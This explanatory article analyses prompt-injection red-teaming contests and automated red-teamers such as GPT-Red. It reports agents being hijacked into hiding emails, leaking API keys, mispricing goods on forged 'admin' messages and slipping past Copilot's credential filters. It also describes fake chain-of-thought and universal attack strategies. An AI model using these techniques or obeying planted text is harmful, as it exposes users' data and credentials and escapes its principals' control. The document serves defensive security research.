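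The contest allowed both direct and indirect attacks. In one direct attack, a user got a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. An indirect attack might use a planted log entry to make an agent change a computer's file permissions.

Gray Swan's UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge offered $171,800 in prizes, funded by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants had to write every attack by hand and keep it private until 30 days after the contest. Software judged the attacks, and contestants who disagreed with a verdict could appeal to a human judge at AISI.

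Half of the prize money went to the people who broke the most combinations of model and scenario. A second success on the same combination earned no extra points, so a contestant with a working attack had good reason to try it on other combinations. The first 50 newcomers to succeed each received $100. The ten highest scorers could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI.

The prize fund works out to less than $3 per successful attack, compared with an average of nearly $1,000 per valid report on HackerOne. However, each of those reports describes a flaw in a real product, while most of the contest's successful attacks were further examples of failures the organisers had already seen.

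In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft reports that the success rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. In a 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan put the average at one violation in every 25 chats. The totals in the paper give about one in 29, or 3.4%.

The paper also gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% for both together. Indirect attacks therefore seem to have worked far more often, which matters for any agent that reads strangers' text. These rates can't be shares of all 1.8 million attempts, because the combined rate would then be 3.4%.

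After the contest, Zou and colleagues picked 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over from one model to another, depending on the model. These figures are much higher than the contestants' success rates because they assume an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, while contestants were still searching for them.

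### Attacks that the user must not notice

In the 2025 challenge, a broken rule counted as a success even if the user would have spotted it immediately. Gray Swan's next large contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, usually required the agent to also hide the attack from the user. It ran for three weeks in late 2025 and offered $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants and 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

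In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as a mailbox or a shop. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a marketing message in the inbox contains the attacker's text. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user gets an ordinary-looking answer and misses the deadline.

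In most scenarios, an attempt had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, then a language model scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it gave any sign of the attack. Seven scenarios used only the program and did not test whether the answer concealed the attack.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. The requirement to stay hidden lowered both rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the second judge in about half of those. Opus took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and its answer passed in only about a quarter of those. After a harmful action, a user of Opus would therefore have been more likely than a user of Gemini to get some warning.

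Agents that used tools failed more often (4.8%) than those that operated a computer (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents and suspect that the models had seen similar material in their safety training. If so, agents may have failed more often in the other scenarios partly because those scenarios were artificial.

Contestants had several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action the agent had to take. Someone attacking a stranger's mail assistant would have to guess which emails were in the inbox. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the separate filters some of them use with their models. It turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those that lacked it.

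However, contestants had only one place to put their text and could not follow up after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this kind of single-turn attack. This is reasonable given the contestants' extra knowledge, but the rates are averages that include beginners' first attempts, so a skilled attacker might do better.

### How to read an attack success rate

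The arena's success rate depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. An attempt was one chat in which a contestant tried an attack on one model in one scenario. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, and an organiser could honestly report either figure as the success rate.

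The gap between models also depends on how it is measured. The table compares the arena's strongest and weakest models in three ways. The second row excludes four scenarios from a trial round.

| What the figure measures | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
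| Share of 2,679 proven attacks that worked in a later test | 2.5% | 45% |

The first row shows a company how often a careless attacker will succeed, while the second matters more if the concern is a persistent attacker, who needs only one success.

Even a small success rate per attempt can give an attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. If each attempt is independent and has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). At Gemini's rate of 8.5%, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance.

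*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a real example of this gap. Gray Swan tested Reflection's Beam model with Shade, an automated red-teamer that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual indirect injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios Shade found at least one that did.

The 63% is a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. If an agent refuses one version of an attack, it will probably refuse a version with two words changed. Someone who tries 200 slight variations of a bad idea has much less than a 63% chance. A contestant who studies each refusal and tries something different may do better.

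Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario, and in 24 scenarios no attempt succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, and contestants had spread their attempts evenly, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attempts. Contestants may have neglected some of the 24, but Opus was probably very hard to fool in many scenarios and much easier to fool in a few.

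The 0.5% rate also covers attempts made while searching for an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker can search in private, as Zenity did when it sent calendar invitations between its own accounts, and send the victim only the version that worked, so 50% is more relevant to that victim than 0.5%.

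In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) gives a different reason to worry about low success rates, which is that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. But few of those texts will contain an attack, so multiplying 0.5% by all of an agent's incoming mail would greatly exaggerate the number of successful attacks.

### Why attacks carried over to weaker models

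For the later test in the table, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario and tried them all on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never succeeded on Opus 4.5, but succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

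The researchers attribute this to safety training, which teaches a strong model to refuse simple tricks. An attack that works on a weak model may rely on such a trick and therefore fail on a strong one. An attack that works on a strong model has to exploit something the training did not remove, such as the general tendency to follow instructions, which all the models share.

Selection could produce much of the same pattern. An attack strong enough to break a well-defended model may also break weaker ones, even if the models share no specific flaw. Contestants could also take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it to others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. The 44 attacks on Opus are a small sample.

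Tests that use only attacks collected from weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is. Opus resisted every attack taken from Qwen, but contestants beat it in 13 scenarios with their own attacks.

A model's resistance to attack depends on more than its general ability. The arena's attack success rates correlated only weakly with the models' scores on a hard science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models resisted better. The maker's training methods probably matter more than ability alone, and they can improve quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, which Dziemian and colleagues added for the later test, failed against 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for its predecessor.

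### A few people found the most useful attacks

A few skilled people among the 464 participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Their influence is clearest in what the paper calls universal attacks, which worked in several scenarios and on several models with changes to a sentence or a few words.

Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of these. The broadest contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation and the attacker's text as the controls. The next three groups covered eight, seven and five scenarios, and each also came from a single person. The last group covered three scenarios and had nine authors.

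If the person who wrote the first group of attacks had not entered, the paper might have reported no universal attack that worked in more than eight scenarios. A contest with twice as many participants could therefore reveal little more if it didn't attract the few people who can write such attacks.

The best contestants came from both inside and outside the security profession. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, Fredrikson told Kahn. In the 2025 challenge, one of the joint top scorers worked in application security at the games company Blizzard, according to Croft. Gray Swan (2025) says it had hired more than ten contestants as contractors and paid out over $370,000 in prizes by June 2025.

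The 8,648 successful attacks also represent far fewer distinct ideas. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but counted an attack with one changed word as new. With the help of language models, they sorted the attempts by method into 27 strategies. The most successful was imitating the model's own reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a text can matter more than its label. This strategy worked 4.3% of the time, not far above the average of 3.2%, so the choice of strategy alone explains little of a contestant's success.

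An experiment with automated tools shows why variety matters when training a model on such collections. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers used two tools to attack the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had seen. In each copy's worst case, the attacks hijacked the one trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other in 11.

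The researchers think the larger collection mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. Human contestants are probably more varied than these tools, though a prize for every new combination of model and scenario rewards them for reusing a trick.

### Later rounds and the bounty on production agents

Gray Swan repeated the arena with new scenarios and newer models because results for old models quickly lose their value. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. CrowdStrike, a large security company, also ran a $100,000 contest from 31 August to 29 September.

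The cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, held an attack competition called AgentBeats. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from it, a meaningful share of which used the same approach on different kinds of agent. For instance, a false claim of a manager's approval could fool an expenses assistant or make a purchasing agent order far too much stock. These results, from a separate contest, agree with the arena's evidence for universal attacks.

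On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black (IPI Black). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection put up $300,000 in prize money, more than seven times that of the first arena. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* described IPI Black as a three-week bug bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Contestants were therefore attacking something much closer to what customers use.

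This partly addresses the biggest weakness in the earlier figures, which came from models without their usual filters. Reflection calls IPI Black the largest and most realistic contest of its kind so far, but Reflection is a sponsor and has its own model in the contest. Its report gives no results from the bounty.

Realistic agents bring a new danger, because a hijacked one might do harm outside the test. Gray Swan runs the agents in closed environments and watches for attempts to escape. Kahn reports that a person must also direct each agent, and that the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

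Attacking such agents takes more technical knowledge than tricking a chatbot did. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but he thinks it would have shrunk if the company had not worked to keep members interested. The new platform has exercises for beginners, and the press release headline in Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents IPI Black as a search for the "next generation" of red-teamers. Fredrikson still expects that a student with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

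### Who received the attacks

Gray Swan published only a small part of what contestants found in the first arena. The table shows who received what.

| Recipient | Material from the first arena |
|---|---|
| The public | Scenarios, judging software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL |
| Participating AI companies | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| AISI and CAISI | The full data |
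| Others, on request | A test against the full set of selected attacks |

None of the 95 public attacks worked on any of the closed models when the researchers tried them. They are therefore fairly safe to publish, but of little use to a developer testing a strong model. Dziemian and colleagues describe the universal attacks only in general terms, to prevent misuse. Gray Swan also wanted secrecy because, if every company could train on all the attacks, a good score in later tests would show only that a model had been trained on them.

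As a result, independent researchers can't check the main results without running a new contest, so they have to trust the organisers. Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, its employees are among the paper's authors, and its models came out best. To guard against bias, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each contestant. AISI and CAISI also have the data they would need to challenge the results.

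Smaller companies are at a disadvantage too. A start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model can use the public scenarios and ask Gray Swan for a test, but it won't receive the attacks that worked. Gray Swan, which sells testing and protection, benefits from having those attacks. In 2025 it told contestants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. Shade, its automated red-teamer, did learn from techniques collected in the contests, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. This doesn't contradict what Gray Swan told contestants, since Shade attacks models and does not defend them, but their work has still gone into a commercial product.

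LLMail-Inject's organisers published all 208,095 attacks along with the contest's code. The attacks are therefore available to developers who want to test a defence, but also to attackers.

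## Outside discoveries compared with the labs' own red-teaming

AI companies also attack their own models and products to find flaws, which is called lab red-teaming. People used to do most of this work, but by 2026 OpenAI had trained models to search for attacks without a person writing each one. In July of that year, it reported that its best automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, had far outdone the contestants in Gray Swan's arena.

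### What each side can see and reach

Labs can test a model before anyone else uses it, and they can see information they hide from customers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company has advantages over outside attackers in its access to the inside of its models, knowledge of its own defences and computing power. The company's automated red-teamer tests an attack in a simulator and receives the target agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. An outsider whose attack fails usually sees only an ordinary answer and has to guess what went wrong.

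After an attempt, GPT-Red could often also see the probabilities that the target model had given to each token, which can help to tell a near miss from a hopeless idea. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success so that it repeats what worked. The training took about as much computing power as the same stage of training for recent GPT-5 models. According to *GPT-Red*, no one had documented a larger safety training run.

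Outsiders can test products as customers use them, with add-ons from other companies and settings that nobody at a lab chose. The leak that Invariant Labs found through GitHub's MCP server, for instance, needed software from two companies. Outsiders can also publish failures that a company might choose not to reveal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, to keep its attack skills out of the public's reach. That is sensible, but it prevents others from using GPT-Red to check OpenAI's claims or test other companies' agents.

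Outside discovery and the labs' own red-teaming overlap a little. OpenAI has invited outside experts to test its models since 2022, and Gray Swan runs contests and passes the entrants' attacks on to the labs.

### Twelve broken defences

In October 2025 people still seemed to be the better attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated searches. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

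One of their methods was an automated search. A language model wrote a candidate text, a program tried it on the target, and a second model scored the result from 1 to 10. The first model then revised the more promising texts, for up to 800 tries per task. In a standard test, 2% of the fixed attacks had worked against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. The search found a working attack against it in 96% of the tasks.

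Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one in the second run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to planted text, because the second run didn't include the user's request. Without any information about how MELON worked, the search beat it in 76% of tasks on one model, because some attacks happened to take effect only in the first run. With a full description, the search succeeded in 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

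Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the fixed attacks in none. The paper's appendix lists contest success rates of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence, which seems to conflict with people succeeding in every scenario. The contest used a stricter rule that also required the agent to finish the user's task, which may explain the difference.

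The perfect score combines the results of everyone who took part. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run at each scenario, while many people could attempt the same one independently. Nasr and colleagues pointed out these problems themselves and concluded that labs could not yet rely on automated methods alone. They recommended that labs keep testing with people and give them full details of the defences.

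### The red-teamer for Atlas

Two months later OpenAI described an automated red-teamer for its AI browser, Atlas. In the published example, the attacker puts an email in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks from the red-teamer, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users.

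OpenAI wrote that the automated red-teamer had found strategies that did not appear in the company's human testing or in outside reports. This claim is hard to assess because OpenAI published one example and did not say how many new strategies there were. The example attack arrives by email, and Greshake and colleagues had planted instructions in emails almost three years earlier. The main advance may be the length of the attacks. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated tools could make a model output a certain phrase or call one wrong tool, but this one could steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

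### How GPT-Red learned

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. To train it, OpenAI took ordinary agent tasks, such as searching the web or editing code, and let GPT-Red change one thing the agent would read, such as an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red could not alter the user's instructions or how the tools worked.

In each round, GPT-Red received a goal, such as making the agent post a secret key to an outside address. It tried drafts on the defending model, revised them and submitted one final attack. Programs and language models rejected submissions that broke the rules. OpenAI's system then inserted the attack into the defender's task. It rewarded GPT-Red if the attack worked, and the defender if it resisted and still completed the user's task. Training an attacker and a defender against each other in this way is a form of self-play.

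In an early experiment, OpenAI compared an attacker that could learn from each reply with one that made the same number of separate attempts. The attacker that could learn succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Human researchers also learn from each reply, but GPT-Red can repeat the process thousands of times without the fatigue or boredom that people experience.

Milad Nasr, the first author of the October 2025 paper, is also an author of *GPT-Red*, which reached a very different conclusion about people and machines.

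### 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people

OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Gray Swan's first indirect injection arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, the company said that GPT-Red succeeded "on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans".

The human figure can't be the share of scenarios in which somebody succeeded, because contestants beat GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios it faced, and probably in more. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept for later tests include 109 that worked on GPT-5.1. With no more than nine per scenario, these must come from at least 13 scenarios. The two main rounds had 37 scenarios in total, and GPT-5.1 took part only in the second.

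It is less clear what the 13% does count. In the paper, OpenAI calls it an average attack success rate and describes replacing human-written attacks with new ones from its models. The 13% may therefore be the share of those human-written attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. If so, it could include attacks written for other models. GPT-Red, by contrast, submitted an attack only after testing drafts on the actual target.

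Part of GPT-Red's lead over people came from practice on the target. In the same paper, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack and could not test it, but much better once it could try drafts on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red did better still, so its training clearly helped too.

Contestants could practise too, but under worse conditions. They divided their effort among 13 anonymised models, and many were beginners. GPT-5.1 was added late and received the fewest attempts of any model. GPT-Red had spent its whole training attacking OpenAI's models. The contestants' one advantage was being able to read the entire conversation, while GPT-Red usually started with the user's latest message and the text it was going to replace.

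The table compares the two studies. The result depends heavily on whether the people are counted as a crowd, as individuals or as an average.

| Study | How the human figure is calculated | People | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 29 scenarios | Scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, 29 scenarios | Scenarios in which the best individual succeeded | 75% | 69% |
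| *GPT-Red*, replica of the arena | Apparently an average over human attacks | 13% | 84% |

GPT-Red is probably a much stronger attacker than the search from October 2025, and stronger than most contestants when someone else has already chosen the scenario. The results don't show that it would beat the best contestants if both had the same target, information and number of tries. OpenAI also ran the test itself, using its own replica, attacker and defender. The company cautions in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

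### Who found fake chain-of-thought attacks first?

OpenAI also credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, which OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought. An attacker's text imitates a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the model treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. In one of OpenAI's tests, a search result containing such text led a model to send simulated user data to an outside address.

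This was also the contestants' most successful strategy in the arena, where they used it in 13,878 attempts in late 2025. OpenAI does not mention those attempts when it claims the discovery. In a footnote, it says the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and it credits concurrent work by Ye and colleagues, apparently their paper on role confusion.

OpenAI gives no date for the discovery. The paper names GPT-5.2 as the first product it trained with GPT-Red's precursors, while the announcement names GPT-5.3. The early version could have found the attack before, during or after the contest. The two claims also concern slightly different attacks, because the announcement calls the discovery a class of direct prompt injection, while the contestants' attacks were indirect.

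OpenAI employees contributed to the arena paper, and the company received contestants' attacks on its own models. GPT-Red could still easily have reached the same idea by itself, because it earns a reward whenever an attack succeeds, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it did. Contestants had used the attack by late 2025, and the public record contains no earlier dated example from OpenAI, so it does not settle who was first. Preamble's private discovery raised a similar problem in 2022.

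### Gains in GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to improve its own defences, and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Fake chain-of-thought attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded.

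Two further tests used the arena's scenarios. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the replica, fewer than 4% of its attempts worked. OpenAI also replayed the contestants' attacks and recorded no successes after a person corrected one grading error.

These are large improvements, but some of the tests are easier than they look. Replaying months-old attacks is the same kind of test that had made the 12 defences seem safe. GPT-Red does adapt to its target, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and could well have learned their patterns. OpenAI therefore also tested GPT-5.6 on material kept out of its training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all tasks for coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in the easiest of these sets, but just over 50% in the hardest, which used strong attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

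GPT-5.6 probably differed from earlier models in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that GPT-Red caused the gains. In a smaller experiment that gives better evidence, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: one that never learned, one that never learned but could test its drafts, and one that trained alongside the defender. The third produced the fastest improvement and the most resistant defender. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer, which is important because a model can resist attacks simply by doing less.

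Other labs publish such tests in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic used Gray Swan's Shade for the Claude Opus 4.5 card, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues cite xAI's card for Grok 4 as an example of testing with a fixed set of known attacks. A low attack success rate against Shade is much better evidence that a model is secure than the same rate against a fixed set, so readers can't compare two cards by their percentages alone.

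### More attacks, less protection

Automated red-teamers can produce thousands of working attacks, but a large collection is not always good training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that Zorz reported, in which training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 4,282 attacks from one tool protected it better than training it on 7,132 from another. The second tool had looked stronger, succeeding at least once in 69% of 560 simulated tasks, compared with 33% for the first.

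The researchers also ran both tools against a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained copies of each model in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the copy chose its own actions and was rewarded if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate correct actions recorded earlier. The table shows in how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful of three unfamiliar attack methods hijacked the copy.

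| Model and training | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Only the first row has a large difference. In the other three, the gap is one or two tasks, and in one of them the larger collection did better. The two collections for Llama were almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of volume. The study is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee more protection, but weak evidence that a smaller collection is generally better.

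The likely explanation is that an automated attacker is rewarded whenever an attack works, so it can keep earning rewards with one good trick instead of finding others. It can apply that trick to hundreds of tasks by changing only the names and wording. For example, if thousands of attacks all falsely claim that the user's task is already finished, the defender may learn to ignore only that claim. The attacker can look more successful as it repeats the trick, because each new task it breaks raises its score.

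He and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe how each attack worked. They combined the descriptions into lists of basic strategies and measured how well the lists explained attacks from another source. The scores for both tools soon stopped rising during training, even though the number of attacks kept growing, which suggests that the tools had stopped finding new ideas.

Variety may not account for the whole difference in the first row. The copy that resisted better also completed fewer ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, 55% compared with 61% for the other copy. It may have resisted some attacks because it gave up on tasks more easily.

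Other developers have run into the same repetition. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) described a trained red-teamer that often settled on a few tactics, and proposed rewarding it for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. A similar reward for new strategies, combined with a new way of training the defender, let He and colleagues reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks to between 0% and 10% in one standard test. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI gave it many defenders with different weaknesses.

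Outside researchers, such as people who use an agent at home or audit it for a client, may try a channel that nobody at the lab had included in its tests. A new defender may force a lab's automated attacker to change its wording or its argument, but the attacker still works on tasks that its developers chose.

### Flaws in a model and flaws in a product

During training, GPT-Red is given the place where its text will appear and the criterion for success. This works well for finding words that fool a model. Outsiders examining products found that a browser extension accepts forged clicks and that a trusted Microsoft service can carry data past a filter. GPT-Red's training would not reveal such flaws, because they lie outside the text that GPT-Red may change.

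Each kind of discovery leads to a different fix. Better training only makes attacks less likely to work, but it can protect every product that uses the new model, including products the lab has never seen. Changing one product's software can block a route of attack completely, as when Perplexity stopped Comet from opening local files, but doesn't protect other products.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on two working agents. One was Vendy, an AI system built by Andon Labs to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers through the messaging app Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation before attacking the real machine. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red's messages contained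 invented details that made them appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

The Vendy attack worked through the model, but it also exposed a flaw in the product, which apparently relied on a message's text to identify its sender. A program could probably have checked the sender's Slack account instead. OpenClaw's developers made a similar fix when they replaced usernames with permanent account numbers. A lab's automated red-teamer can therefore find product flaws if its developers let it attack a whole product.

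The second agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks, which had not been part of GPT-Red's training. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones. This test was closer to a real product than the arena replica was, though OpenAI still chose the tasks.

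Outsiders can automate their work as well. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), from two universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, used commercial models to attack Claude Code and Codex, each running three open-weight models. Before trying an attack, their system had to state why it should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. The system kept only explanations that were repeatedly confirmed, and the researchers sorted the resulting 117 into eight families. Some weaknesses appeared in both agents, others only with a particular model, agent or type of task.

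Their tests also show that the software around a model can strongly affect how often attacks succeed. In one set of 98 tasks, they replayed the same published attacks on the same models in both agents. With MiniMax-M2.7, the attacks worked in 53% of tasks in Claude Code and 16% in Codex. With Kimi-K2.6, they worked in 37% in Claude Code and 58% in Codex. Which agent was safer depended on the model, so a company that tests a model by itself can't assume that the result will hold in another company's product.

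Mao and colleagues also used their explanations to design repairs. By removing the conditions the attacks relied on, they lowered the attack success rate in another set of tasks by 41 percentage points, 14 more than the best general-purpose defence they tried.

GPT-Red has gaps that people can still fill. SiliconANGLE reports that it is weak at attacks that take several exchanges and has limited coverage of attacks hidden in images. Three weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-Red, Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas. Atlas may not have been running GPT-5.6 when Zenity tested it, so this does not disprove OpenAI's results. But Zenity could test one kind of attack on several competing companies' products, while OpenAI has published results for GPT-Red only against its own models and an agent in its own office.

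## How companies treated the reports: bounties, quiet fixes and missing CVEs

Aonan Guan, who had found the NLWeb flaw with Lei Wang, also tested one kind of attack on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Starting in October 2025, Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that text written by strangers on GitHub could make the agents reveal credentials. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them. When Guan published the work on 15 April 2026, none had issued a CVE or an advisory.

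### "Comment and Control"

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as when someone opens a pull request. Some of these jobs run an AI agent. A job often needs credentials, such as a key for a paid AI service or a token that lets it change the repository, and the project's maintainer stores these with GitHub.

Guan noticed that agents in such jobs put titles, descriptions and comments from GitHub into the model's prompt. On a public repository, almost anyone can write that text. The agents could also run commands on a machine that held the credentials, and they posted their results where others could read them. A single job therefore met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. In *Comment And Control*, Guan (2026) named the attack after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct infected computers,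 because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen data.

The first product was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. Text in a pull request's title made the agent run commands, and the agent published the credentials it found as if they were a flaw in the code. In Google's Gemini CLI Action, the text was in an issue's title and comments, and the agent posted its own API key in a public comment.

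GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had added three defences outside the model: a filter that kept credentials away from the agent's commands, a scan for credentials in anything the agent was about to publish, and a firewall that limited which sites the agent could contact. Guan got past all three because the filter covered only part of the running software, the scan missed disguised credentials, and the firewall had to let the agent publish to GitHub. The attack's instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so a maintainer could assign the issue to Copilot without seeing them.

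Copilot needed a person to assign the issue, but the other two agents could start as soon as the attacker posted. Guan considers this automatic start a critical difference from ordinary indirect prompt injection, where the victim asks an agent to read something. It makes the attack more dangerous, but the method is the same. Zhang and colleagues' emails also worked on agents that checked the mailbox on a schedule.

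Many projects were probably safe from the pull-request attack. Strangers usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and by default GitHub does not give credentials to jobs started by pull requests from forks. Guan points out that some projects override this setting but does not say how many.

### Three companies' responses

Guan reported the Anthropic flaw through HackerOne in October 2025, at first with a harmless demonstration. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal access tokens or its API key, and Guan showed that it could (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, The Register). In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100.

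Anthropic also blocked the command that Guan had used and added a warning to the documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Anthropic may have paid so little because it thought Guan had used the tool in a way it was never meant for, but then it is odd that the company rated the flaw critical. None of the three companies answered Lyons' questions.

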